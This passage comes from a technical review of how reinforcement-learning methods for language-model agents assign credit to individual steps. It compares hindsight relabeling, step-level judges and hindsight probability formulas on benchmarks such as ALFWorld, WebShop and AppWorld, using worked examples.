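The formula also assumes that every good pair adds the same amount. But the first 500 failures raised success by 2.8 points, while going from 3,000 to 5,000 failures raised it by only 0.7, about a sixteenth as much per failure. There's no reason to expect the harm from bad pairs to shrink at the same rate.

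The harm from each bad pair also doesn't seem to be fixed. If the formula is fitted to the results with and without the confidence filter, a bad pair hurts about 2.6 times as much as a good pair helps, and relabeling stops helping at around 28% noise. Random instructions make nearly every label wrong, so by this formula they should have done much worse than successes alone, but they did better.

The formula's most serious problem is that it treats errors as independent. At 2.9% noise, about 62 of the 2,144 accepted pairs are wrong. If those errors are scattered over many kinds of request, correct examples outnumber them in every kind. But if all 62 make the same mistake on one kind of request, and the data has only 100 examples of that kind, the agent would learn the wrong behavior for those requests while its average score would barely drop.

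One of Ding's example pairs seems to contain such a mistake. The user asked which of their open issues on a code-hosting site had not been updated in the last 30 days. The site listed 11 open issues, and a filter for recent updates returned 8, so 3 should have been stale. The agent answered that there were 8 open issues, all recently updated. The relabeler turned the task into a request to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates, and the two judges accepted it with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91. The observations contained this information, but the agent's answer had no list and gave the wrong number of issues.

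The second judge is prompted to check whether the observations support every claim in the request. They do, so the judge passes the pair, even though the user would have received a wrong answer. A different model given the same prompt is likely to make the same mistake.

As written, the algorithm can also bypass its two-judge rule. If no attempt passes both judges, it can accept a request that the relabeler itself rated slightly below the threshold and that the second judge never evaluated. Ding doesn't report how often this happens.

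### True labels that teach the wrong thing

A run can satisfy its hindsight goal and still be a bad training example. Suppose the relabeler had given the supplier run the goal "Find out what the third supplier charges." The run contains the answer, but also six unnecessary searches. An agent trained to imitate it would learn to check seven suppliers when asked about one.

To limit wasted actions, *AgentHER* rejects about three-quarters of the runs in which the agent repeated one action three or more times. *Spinning Straw into Gold* labels each run with all the goals the agent achieved, leaves actions irrelevant to a goal out of the training on that goal, and gives some examples more weight than others. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it beat methods trained on the full dataset while using a quarter of the data.

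Unstated rules are harder to deal with. The company might buy only from approved suppliers, and the cheapest supplier might not be on the list. Users seldom write such rules into a request, so the relabeled request won't include them either. The second judge is given only the new request and the run, so it has no rule to check the run against.

Side effects get through for a similar reason. Suppose the agent ordered a sample while comparing suppliers' prices, and the run is relabeled as a price comparison. Ding counts a hindsight goal as valid if the observations support every claim in it and both judges accept it. This definition allows other actions in the run, so the sample order passes, and the agent may learn that comparing prices includes placing orders. The failure detector should catch catastrophic misuse of tools, but a small unwanted order isn't that serious. A stricter rule would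 discard any run in which the agent made a lasting change that isn't part of the new request.

The relabeler can also write requests that no user would make, such as opening a supplier's page and closing it again. In AgentHER, the relabeler is instructed to write natural requests, but neither the second judge nor the human raters had to check whether the requests were natural. The robot method in *Learning from Hindsight* lets the relabeler answer "Nothing" when the arm touched no object, and lets the judge answer "unsure", which earns half the reward. Removing either option reduced the gains. Without "Nothing", runs in which the robot sat idle became noisy examples of success.

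### Rewriting the steps or running them again

AgentHER leaves the agent's actions unchanged, while ECHO, introduced by Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, lets the model rewrite them too. ECHO writes notes for the agent to read before later attempts instead of training it. After each run, a model summarizes what happened, lists goals that it could work out how to reach, and writes a short plan for each. If it already has a plan for a goal, it keeps the shorter one.

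In one test, an agent in a grid of rooms failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way. ECHO wrote a plan for picking up the star, although the agent had never reached it. This gets more out of a run than relabeling alone can, but the plan is only a prediction, whereas a relabeled run records what happened.

The predictions were mostly good. When Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of the plans, it reached the goal with 34. In four of the six failures the agent didn't follow the plan, and in the other two the plan had impossible steps. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than a plain GPT-4o agent's and 42% higher than the next-best method's. The simple setting suited ECHO, since the objects started in the same places every time and every task was to pick one up.

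ECHO did less well when the agent had to answer questions by asking simulated colleagues. It was more accurate than the plain agent and used about 1.6 fewer messages per question, but its accuracy was 4.6% below that of the best alternative. Guessing what a colleague would have replied is presumably harder than guessing where a star is. Ding also built a version of ECHO for fine-tuning, although ECHO wasn't designed for that. It scored 21.6% on the WebArena test, against AgentHER's 26.5%.

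*Improving Language Agents through BREW* checks hindsight goals by having the agent attempt them. BREW builds a knowledge base of written recipes that an agent can look up. A model summarizes a failed run and writes a new task to fit what the agent did. The agent then starts the new task from scratch, and a grader scores the attempt. About half of the attempts pass. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 97.1% of AgentHER's pairs that people rated valid, because a run may have satisfied a request even if the agent can't do it again.

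Relabeling helped BREW on all three of its benchmarks. With BREW's best search method, success rose from 56.8% to 61.7% on computer-use tasks, from 59.1% to 62.5% on customer-service tasks and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks. Relabeling added about 40% to the number of model calls needed to build the knowledge base. The scale was very small, with only 20 to 30 training tasks for each knowledge base. Rerunning a task also requires a sandbox, so it can't be done for something like a customer's refund.

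*Learning from Hindsight* gets some of the same benefit without extra runs. When a GRPO group has a low average reward, the method picks one failed run, writes an instruction for it, and scores every run in the group under that instruction. Some runs fail, and keeping them in the data makes a lucky result look less reliable than it would if only the successes were kept. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), which trains models to follow instructions, also rescores each response under the rewritten instruction instead of assuming that it passes.

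GRPO still has to correct for the robot having followed a different instruction when it acted. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over the steps so far. For long runs, the product is useless. Its median in the robot data was about two trillionths, so most of the data would have had almost no effect on training. *Learning from Hindsight* instead uses each step's ratio on its own, which is slightly biased but stable. On a physical robot arm, the method raised success at a new task from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while plain GRPO reached 22%.

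### Drift toward easy goals

Relabeled goals tend to be easier than what users asked for, because the agent has already reached them. Both of the accepted examples that Ding describes in detail leave out the hard part of the request. The request for stale issues became a request for all open issues. A request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had vegan menus and was open after 9 pm on Sundays became a request for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. An agent trained on thousands of such pairs gets plenty of practice at search but little at meeting difficult conditions.

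Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *Hindsight Planner*. Let $p(z)$ be how often users ask for goal $z$, and $q(z)$ how often the agent's runs happen to achieve it. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward over goals drawn from $p$, but relabeled data trains the policy on goals drawn from $q$. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trained policy will do worse on users' goals, particularly when data is scarce. This doesn't follow in every case, since a policy that is as good as possible at every goal is the best under both distributions. But real models have limited data, and some goals users care about may never appear in $q$ because the agent never achieves them.

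Their alternative is to keep the user's goal and have a model finish the failed run. For example, if an agent washes a pan but leaves it in the wrong place with the tap running, the model adds steps to turn off the tap and put the pan on the dining table. This avoids drift from the user's goal, but the added steps are guesses, as in ECHO.

The evidence on whether drift does much harm is mixed. Ding clustered AgentHER's hindsight goals by meaning and found that they covered 14 of 18 task types, while the original successes covered 11. Only the relabeled goals covered retrieving items that meet a condition, so the relabeler doesn't always drop conditions. But there were 2,144 relabeled goals and only 500 successes, and a larger sample would probably cover more types anyway. The clusters also show what a request is about, not how hard it is. BREW's relabeled runs mostly repeated familiar material,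 raising the number of distinct concepts in its computer-use knowledge base from 23 to 27.

The ToolBench results are more encouraging. When Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B on ToolBench runs, relabeling added 10.8 points on tasks that need a single tool and 12.4 points on tasks that combine tools from different categories. The multi-category tasks started with the lower success rate, so at least on this benchmark the easy goals did not keep the agent from improving on harder ones.

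A developer can also limit the drift by keeping the original goals in training. *Learning from Hindsight* does this and relabels only groups whose average reward is below 0.8, which worked better than relabeling every group. Early in the microwave experiment, the robot often went for a mug when told to close the door, and the relabeler turned some of those attempts into examples of putting the mug inside. By the time the robot closed the door in 94% of attempts, it had stopped going for the mug.

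## Scoring each step after the run has ended

Unlike relabeling, retrospective grading keeps the user's request and scores the steps. The developer chooses what the judge sees, what to ask it, and how its answer changes the training update. The last choice matters because training can still reinforce a step that the judge rates as useless.

### Asking for a verdict on each step

The most direct approach is to ask a judge whether each step was good. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. After each run, a second language model, kept fixed during training, reads the question, every search with its results, and the correct answer. It labels each search good if the search led toward useful information, and bad if the results were misleading or redundant.

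The good searches in a run share one point of credit equally, and the bad ones get none. A search's final advantage is a quarter of this credit plus three-quarters of the usual GRPO advantage. In a run with two good searches and one bad one, each good search gains 0.125. Good searches gain this credit even when every run in the group failed, so the agent can still learn from that group. But the labels never subtract anything, so a bad search in a run with the right answer keeps three-quarters of that run's positive advantage.

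A Qwen2.5-7B agent trained with a judge model of the same size averaged 38.4% accuracy on four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 35.3% without the judge. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because outcome-only training collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 steps, and Zhang and colleagues scored collapsed runs at the last checkpoint before the collapse.

Without the correct answer, the judge's labels helped less, and accuracy was 36.6%. Most of that drop came from one of the four question sets. In the comparison between judges, replacing the 7B model with a 30B one improved accuracy on the other three sets but lowered it by 6.4 points on this one, so the average fell slightly, to 37.7%. For a 3B agent, however, the larger judge raised the average from 34.3% to 36.5%.

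In *StraTA* (2026), Xue, Zhou and colleagues have the agent write a short plan before it starts and keep the plan in view throughout. After the run, the same model rereads it and lists the steps that neither contributed to success nor followed the plan. Each listed step loses 0.1 from its reward. Because a step must fail both tests to be listed, a pointless step avoids the penalty if the plan called for it. So does a guessed account code that departed from the plan, if the agent decides that the guess got the refund approved.

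GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a penalty of 0.1, even though the reward for success is 1. This gives the agent's self-assessment the most influence when there is no success to check it against. When half the attempts succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the penalty lowers a step's advantage by about 0.2. If every attempt fails, the agent lists 10% of the steps, and no other penalties apply, the standard deviation is only 0.03. The listed steps then get an advantage of −3 and all the others get +0.33, although they belong to failed runs.

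With Qwen2.5-7B, StraTA succeeded on 93.1% of tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulation, compared with 79.3% for GRPO. On WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, it reached 84.2% against GRPO's 71.5%. Much of this has nothing to do with grading, since StraTA also adds the plans themselves and a procedure that makes the plans more varied. A test on a 3B model separates the parts:

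| Version of StraTA (3B model) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| Plans and self-judgment | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| Plans and varied planning | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| All three | 88.6% | 73.4% |

On ALFWorld, self-judgment added 2.9 points by itself and 0.7 on top of varied planning, both within the variation between training runs. The WebShop gains were clearer, at 2.7 and 8.8 points. Grading adds little compute because it takes one extra response per agent run, while the run itself takes one per step.

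### Tracing a criterion back to the steps behind it

A judge can also check the whole run against specific criteria and then identify which steps determined whether each criterion was met. This is less vague than asking whether each step was good. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method that never uses the true outcome.

For each task, the agent makes six attempts. The judge, GPT-5.4, writes a list of criteria from the instruction and, after reading each attempt, adds the subgoals and mistakes it finds. It then marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable for every attempt, and cites the responsible steps. DRACO drops any criterion that no attempt failed. An attempt's reward is its passes minus its fails, divided by the number of criteria that applied, so six passes and two fails give 0.5. GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage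 per attempt as usual.

The citations determine how that advantage is divided among the steps, but its total stays the same. A step's quality is the share of the criteria citing it that passed, and a step that no criterion cites gets the average quality. If the attempt's advantage is positive, steps receive credit in proportion to their quality. If it is negative, they receive blame in proportion to one minus their quality.

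In a four-step refund run with steps of equal length, an agent might look up the order (quality 1), read the refund policy (1), guess the account code (0) and write to the customer (0.5).

| Step | Quality | If the run's advantage is −0.5 | If it is +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Reads the policy | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Guesses the code | 0 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Writes to the customer | 0.5 | −0.67 | +0.4 |

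GRPO would give every step an advantage of −0.5 in a bad run or +0.5 in a good one. DRACO assigns most of the blame for a bad run to the guess and withholds credit for the guess in a good run. But it can't penalize the guess in a good run, because a step's advantage never has the opposite sign to the run's.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, and tested it on 168 others. The untrained model completed 69.4% of the test tasks. Training on the true outcome raised this to 80.0%. Using the judge's criteria without step credit raised it to 82.1%, and the full method raised it to 85.3%.

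Most of DRACO's gain came from the criteria, and step credit added 3.2 points. That figure is uncertain because Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs. Even random rewards raised the score to 74.0%. Step credit also seems to depend on having specific criteria. When the judge used one fixed list for all tasks, step credit added only 0.8 points, and on a harder set of test tasks it lowered the score by 1.1 points.

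Gandhi and colleagues point out that an agent can improve even when credit goes to the wrong steps, so a better final score doesn't prove that credit was assigned correctly. Their judge cost $1,607 for 100 training steps. When the agent judged itself instead, the cost fell to $316, with a score of 81.1%.

*TRCA* (2026), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, also uses written criteria but checks them one step at a time. A language model writes the criteria for each type of task before training starts, and no judge model runs during training. *TRCA* compares each step with the criteria using only the action and the situations before and after it. The criteria cover finding relevant information, carrying out part of the task, and issuing invalid commands. For a request to cool a potato and put it on the table, they might cover finding the potato, cooling it, and typing a command that the simulation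 can't parse.

Most of the reward for the first two kinds goes to steps that meet a criterion for the first time, so the agent can't collect that part repeatedly. A smaller part goes to every step that meets a criterion. For each step, TRCA adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and compares the total with those of other attempts that reached a similar situation. The criteria could score steps during the run, so TRCA is a useful comparison for methods that need to know how the run ended.

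TRCA's main advantage is that it works before the agent has any successes. Early in training, 96.5% of a 1.5B model's runs failed, and 85.6% of its groups contained no successful run. Yet human annotators and a strong language model found a useful signal, such as a valid command or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs. With Qwen2.5-7B, TRCA reached 94.5% on ALFWorld and 83.8% on WebShop, compared with 83.3% and 75.0% for GRPO. However, household tasks fall into a few regular types, so criteria written in advance fit them well. Covering a month of an office agent's work would require far more criteria.

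### What the outcome reveals about an action

A third way to score steps doesn't ask for an opinion at all. Suppose an agent takes a certain action half the time, but that action makes up 75% of the choices in successful runs. The action must help, and the size of the shift shows by how much. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019):

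$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\right) Z \;\middle|\; s,a\right]$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Z$ is the run's return, taken to be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The hindsight probability $h(a\mid s,Z)$ is how often it took that action among runs that passed through the same situation and ended with return $Z$. The average is over runs in which the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$.

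In the example, each success that follows the action earns credit of $1 - 0.5/0.75 = 1/3$, and failures earn nothing. To check this, suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed. The agent took the action in 50 runs, and 30 of those succeeded (75% of all 40 successes). Its success rate with the action is 60%, against 40% overall, so the true advantage is 0.2. The formula gives $30 \times 1/3 = 10$ points of credit over 50 runs, or 0.2 per run, which matches. The alternative action succeeded in 10 of its 50 runs. Each of those successes earns $1 - 0.5/0.25 = -1$, for an average of −0.2 per run, which matches the difference between its 20% success rate and the overall 40%.

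Bayes' rule shows why this works in general. The hindsight probability after a success is

$$h(a\mid s,1) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

so $\pi/h$ equals $P(\text{success}\mid s)/P(\text{success}\mid s,a)$. Multiplying one minus this fraction by the action's success rate leaves $P(\text{success}\mid s,a) - P(\text{success}\mid s)$, which is the advantage. The one exception is an action that never succeeds. It has no successes to earn negative credit from, so the formula gives it zero when its true advantage is negative.

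Applied to the 1,000 refund runs, the formula gives:

| | Files the form | Guesses the code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Hindsight probability after approval | 90/360 = 0.25 | 270/360 = 0.75 |
| Credit for each approved run | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Approval rate | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average credit (the true advantage) | +0.54 | −0.06 |

Outcome-only training gave each of the 270 lucky guesses +0.64, but here each one gets −0.2, even though the refund was approved. The 10 refused forms get zero instead of −0.36. The averages are the same as before, but the scores of individual runs vary much less, so the agent should need fewer runs to learn which action is better.

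Using the outcome this way is valid because the formula explicitly compares probabilities that depend on the outcome with probabilities that don't, so luck cancels out on average. Hindsight Experience Replay goes wrong because it treats the first kind as if it were the second.

The hindsight probability $h$ can be hard to find. In the refund case, it comes from counting 360 approvals of the same kind of request, but anyone with those counts could compare the approval rates directly, without $h$. In a forty-step task, the agent may never be in exactly the same situation twice, so $h$ has to be estimated.

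Errors in the estimate can change the sign of the credit. Suppose a model is given the fact that finance approved the refund, and it estimates a 95% probability, instead of 75%, that the agent guessed the code. The credit for a lucky guess then becomes $1 - 0.9/0.95$, or about +0.05, so training encourages guessing. Any estimate above 90% has this effect.

### Prompting a model for the hindsight probability

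Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate $h$. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the agent's own model instead. It adds the successful end state to the prompt and calculates how probable each of the agent's actions would have been with that information. This takes only about 8% of training time because the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

HCAPO divides each step's score by the average score in the run, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the return (discounted for steps far from the end). It then subtracts the group's average from this number and adds the difference, measured in standard deviations, to the GRPO advantage.

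The formula, however, divides by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO substitutes an average over the different actions in a single run. Tan and colleagues correctly note that an action's ordinary probability is the average of its hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes, but this doesn't justify averaging over different actions. An action that was obvious all along, such as clicking the only button on a page, can therefore score well without having made success any more likely.

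The scores can also be too low for preparatory steps. Tan and colleagues found that the model easily recognized a step like cleaning an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the object or opening the cupboard. Averaging each step's score with the next step's raised the 7B model's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%, but made almost no difference for a 1.5B model.

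*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) calculates the missing probability. It scores each action twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that contains the final observation, and takes the ratio of the two scores. It then divides this ratio by the run's average, applies the same limits as HCAPO, and multiplies by the discounted return. The result is compared with those of other attempts that passed through nearly the same situation. On WebShop, a 1.5B model succeeded 79.4% of the time with this method and 75.8% with the hindsight score alone, so comparing each action with its ordinary probability seems to help.

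RELACE's scores still differ from true hindsight probabilities. Its second prompt replaces the user's request with an instruction to reach the exact final observation, rather than adding the outcome to the request, so the ratio also reflects the loss of the original instruction. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the average score was 0.92 with the original prompt and 0.28 with the hindsight prompt. True hindsight probabilities would show the opposite pattern, since learning how a run ended should on average make the actions that led there look more likely. Dividing by the run's average ratio removes the overall drop, but the unfamiliar prompt may lower the scores of some steps in the run more than others. The gap narrowed with training, and the averages were 0.92 and 0.69 over the last 50 training steps.

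HCAPO and RELACE also use the ratio differently from the formula it comes from. That version of the formula averages over everything the agent might have done in the situation, while both methods multiply the return by $h/\pi$ only for the action the agent took. Even with perfect probabilities, this would value filing the form at $2.5 \times 0.9 = 2.25$, when its true value is 0.9, and guessing at 0.25, when its true value is 0.3. The order is right but the gap is exaggerated, which is one reason to limit the ratio. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their scores as practical proxies and do not claim that they are unbiased.

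A trained model isn't necessarily better than a prompted one. In *HISR*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) hide one action at a time and train a model to predict it from the rest of the run, including later steps. They divide the action's probability under this model by its probability under the policy, $\pi$, and add up the ratios over the steps that serve one subgoal. But the later steps often reveal the action. If the next observation is "You open the fridge", the model can be almost certain that the agent opened the fridge, whether or not that was useful. The ratio is then close to $1/\pi$, which is largest for the actions the policy was least likely to take. Harutyunyan and colleagues' formula avoids this by conditioning on the return alone.

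Zhang's survey classes judges' scores and probability ratios as proxies for credit unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when the agent continues from the scored step or does something else instead.

### What happens to a lucky guess

The formula's most useful property is that it can give negative credit to a step in a successful run, as it does for the guessed account codes. HCAPO and RELACE both remove this property by setting the hindsight part of a step's advantage to zero when it is negative and the run succeeded. This is meant to protect good steps from noisy scores, but it also lets a lucky guess keep all the positive advantage it got from the outcome.

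Most of the other methods also rarely or never penalize the guess. DRACO can reduce the guess's advantage to zero, and CriticSearch can reduce it by a quarter. StraTA can make it negative, but mainly in groups where nearly every attempt succeeded. TRCA can make it negative in any group if the guess scores badly against the criteria. The milder methods can still make guessing less common, but only if the agent sometimes tries a better action. That action is then reinforced more strongly, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of guessing can fall.

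This caution may be sensible when the scores are unreliable, but it means these experiments provide little evidence about how well the full formula would work with a language model's estimates. Later sections cover how often judges are right about individual steps.

### How much the step scores add

Four of the methods were tested on ALFWorld and WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B. GiGPO, another method in the table, uses neither a judge nor hindsight. It compares the returns of attempts that passed through the same situation and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

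| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | Method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| StraTA | 79.3% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 84.2% |
| TRCA | 83.3% | 90.8% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 72.8% | 83.8% |
| RELACE | 83.3% | 94.3% | 97.7% | 75.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% |

Each row shows the baselines as that method's paper reports them, so the same baseline can differ between rows. GRPO's WebShop score, for example, ranges from 66.1% to 75.0%. HCAPO's 7.7-point gain on WebShop would disappear against the higher figure, which is above HCAPO's own score.

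GiGPO also achieves most of HCAPO's improvement on ALFWorld. In the HCAPO comparison, GiGPO gains 13.2 points over GRPO and HCAPO gains 13.8. On question answering with search, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO, but HCAPO's seven individual scores average 47.3%. The evidence that HCAPO's hindsight term improves on plain GRPO is better. When Tan and colleagues raised the term's weight from 0 to 1 for a 1.5B model, success on ALFWorld rose steadily from 72.8% to 87.0%.

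RELACE leads GiGPO more clearly, by 3.4 points on ALFWorld and 3.9 on WebShop. But the two used different discount factors, 0.6 for RELACE and 0.95 for GiGPO. At 0.6, a success ten steps away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one, compared with about 60% at 0.95. RELACE therefore favors quick solutions much more strongly, which may explain some of its lead.

These benchmarks are also narrow. Chakrabarti and Indurthi tested GPT-5.6 Sol on them without special training, and it scored 86.0% on ALFWorld and 25.3% on WebShop, well below a trained 7B model. High scores on them show that a method can teach a small model a specific environment, but they are weaker evidence about long, varied work.

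### What each method needs to know

CriticSearch works best when it is given the correct answer, which a developer has for a quiz question but not for most customer requests. Without the answer, it still beat outcome-only training by 1.3 points.

HCAPO and RELACE work without an answer key but require successful runs. Both multiply their scores by the return, which is zero for a failed run, so the hindsight scores can't distinguish one step of a failed run from another. If every attempt fails, neither method gets a training signal from the outcome, and the same is true of GRPO. Both also require a reliable verdict on each run, because if a failure is recorded as a success, its steps are scored as contributions to a success.

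StraTA's self-judgment and TRCA's criteria can score the steps of failed runs, but both methods still use the true outcome for the rest of the training signal. Only DRACO doesn't use the true outcome at all, so it is the closest fit for work that nobody checks. But with DRACO, the judge's criteria define what counts as success. If the judge has no access to a company policy against guessing account codes, it may never write a criterion that a guess would fail.

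All of these experiments also gave the agent several attempts at each task, from five in CriticSearch to 32 in StraTA. A deployed agent handles a given refund request only once. A judge can still label the steps of that run, but most of the formulas that turn labels into advantages need other attempts at the same request for comparison.

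## What a judge gains from seeing the whole run

Retrospective grading assumes that seeing the later steps of a run helps a judge score the earlier ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* by separately varying how much of the run the judge sees and what question it answers.

The judge sees either the run up to the step it is scoring, without that step's result (prefix grading), or the whole run. It then answers one of two questions. The success question is how likely the agent is to complete the task within its remaining steps if it takes this action and then carries on as usual. The contribution question is whether the action made a useful contribution toward the goal. Only the contribution question comes with warnings that later failure doesn't erase earlier progress and that later success doesn't make a detour useful, so these warnings may account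 for part of any difference between the two questions' results.

Most of the results come from Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe AI. A decision model returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, which makes it fast and cheap.

### A poor agent can be a useful judge

Jev did poorly at household tasks when it chose the actions itself, completing 42.9% of them in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. It completed only 14.7% of the tasks that require cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere, but 70.8% of those with two objects that can be put away in either order.

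In a typical failure, the agent stands at the table with a cold mug and puts it down, when the task was to put a heated mug there. Liu and colleagues collected 116 moments of this kind. On average, Jev gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and only 14.6% to the steps toward heating, cleaning or cooling it. When they cut the goal to something like "heat a mug", the probability of those steps rose to 77.6%. Jev can therefore identify the right step, but an easier part of the goal draws probability away from it.

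The same weakness appears when Jev grades a run from the prefix. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. The table shows Jev's answers to the contribution question for eight of the twelve steps.

| Step | Prefix | Prefix plus the step's result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Looks around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
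| 4. Takes the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 6. Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7. Takes it out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8. Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9. Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10. Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 12. Puts the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Given only the prefix, Jev rates putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Adding only the immediate result of each step makes both scores worse. The score for opening the microwave rises to 0.66 once Jev can see the agent heat the mug. With the whole run visible, that score rises to 0.76 and the score for putting the cold mug away falls to 0.60. This is still higher than the scores for taking the mug out and going to the microwave, which began to correct the mistake.

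The prefix already contained enough information to judge step 9, since the goal called for a heated mug and the agent was standing at a microwave with a cold one. Hindsight made up for the judge's poor planning here more than it supplied missing facts. This fits the finding in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) that Jev does well when it can judge the answer from the information it is given. For example, it chose the best response in 98% of simple two-player games once it knew the opponent's move. A judge that plans better might gain less from seeing the whole run.

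All six models that Liu and colleagues tested gave higher scores to the first step of a successful recovery when they could see the whole run. Jev's average rose from 0.41 to 0.59. But the test included only runs that succeeded, so a judge that raised every score whenever a run succeeded would have shown the same pattern.

### Why the success question wastes hindsight

A better test is whether the judge can distinguish between steps in the same run. Liu and colleagues used the simulator's records to label the steps of 462 runs. Some steps achieved a subgoal, such as heating the mug, while others changed nothing and revealed nothing new. Jev then scored the steps with the whole run visible.

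| Question | Achieves a subgoal | Other steps | Changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this action help? | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Will the task succeed? | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Within a run, the average gap between the useful and useless steps was 0.36 with the contribution question and 0.05 with the success question.

A judge that sees only the steps so far can reasonably be asked whether the run will succeed, because the agent's chances rise and fall as it makes progress or mistakes. A good answer would estimate the Q-value of the latest action. Once the judge can see how the run ended, the answer is the same at every step: the outcome, which the developer already had.

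The 0.36 gap doesn't show how much hindsight helps, because Liu and colleagues didn't run this test with prefixes. It also compares only the clearest cases, leaving out the middle group, which includes preparatory steps such as opening the microwave. If a run had four subgoal steps, a perfect judge would give them the four highest scores. Even with the contribution question and the whole run visible, Decider v1.2, an open-weight decision model, left 36.5% of the subgoal steps out of the top places and 57.1% of the useless steps out of the bottom places.

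### Training on the scores

Liu and colleagues then had Jev score every action of an agent in training. They added the scores to GRPO's advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{out}}_{i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s})$$

Here $A^{\text{out}}_{i}$ is the outcome-only advantage of run $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is the judge's score for step $t$ of that run, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score of all steps in the group of eight runs. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. Because $\bar{s}$ is subtracted, the judge's score raises a step's advantage only if it is above the group's average.

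The judge's scores for the twelve steps of the mug run average 0.51 when it sees only the prefix and 0.62 when it sees the whole run. If the other runs in the group had the same averages, grading from the prefix would raise the advantage of putting the cold mug away by 0.14 and lower that of opening the microwave by 0.15. Grading with the whole run visible would instead lower the first by 0.01 and raise the second by 0.07.

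The formula also shows what happens with the success question. Suppose the judge always works out the outcome correctly, so that $s_{i,t}$ is 1 throughout a successful run and 0 throughout a failed one. The centered score is then the outcome-only advantage multiplied by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's outcomes, and the formula reduces to

$$A_{i,t} = (1 + \lambda\sigma)\,A^{\text{out}}_{i}$$

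When half the steps belong to successful runs, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and every advantage grows by a quarter. No step's advantage rises relative to the others in its run, and a group of eight failures still provides no training signal. A real judge will also misread some outcomes, which adds errors to a previously error-free signal.

The table shows results for a 1.5B model in ALFWorld and WebShop, the shopping simulation. The two middle columns combine the paper's figures for individual task types.

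| Training signal | ALFWorld, all tasks | Tasks with a required order | Other tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 72.8% | – | – | 56.8% |
| Prefix, "will it succeed?" | 79.0% | 75.0% | 82.9% | 67.7% |
| Prefix, "did it help?" | 78.3% | 79.9% | 76.9% | 66.6% |
| Whole run, "will it succeed?" | 69.3% | 70.6% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Whole run, "did it help?" | 82.9% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 71.4% |

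Showing the judge the whole run and asking the contribution question worked best in both environments. It also helped a 7B model, which reached 83.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for outcome-only training. On WebShop the model reached 73.6%, compared with 66.1%.

On ALFWorld, this combination's lead over prefix grading comes mostly from tasks with a required order, such as heating an object before placing it. On the other tasks, it was only 2.3 points ahead of prefix grading with the same question, and prefix grading with the success question beat both. This supports the explanation that hindsight helps with steps whose value only becomes clear later, but it also means the benefit depends on how common such steps are.

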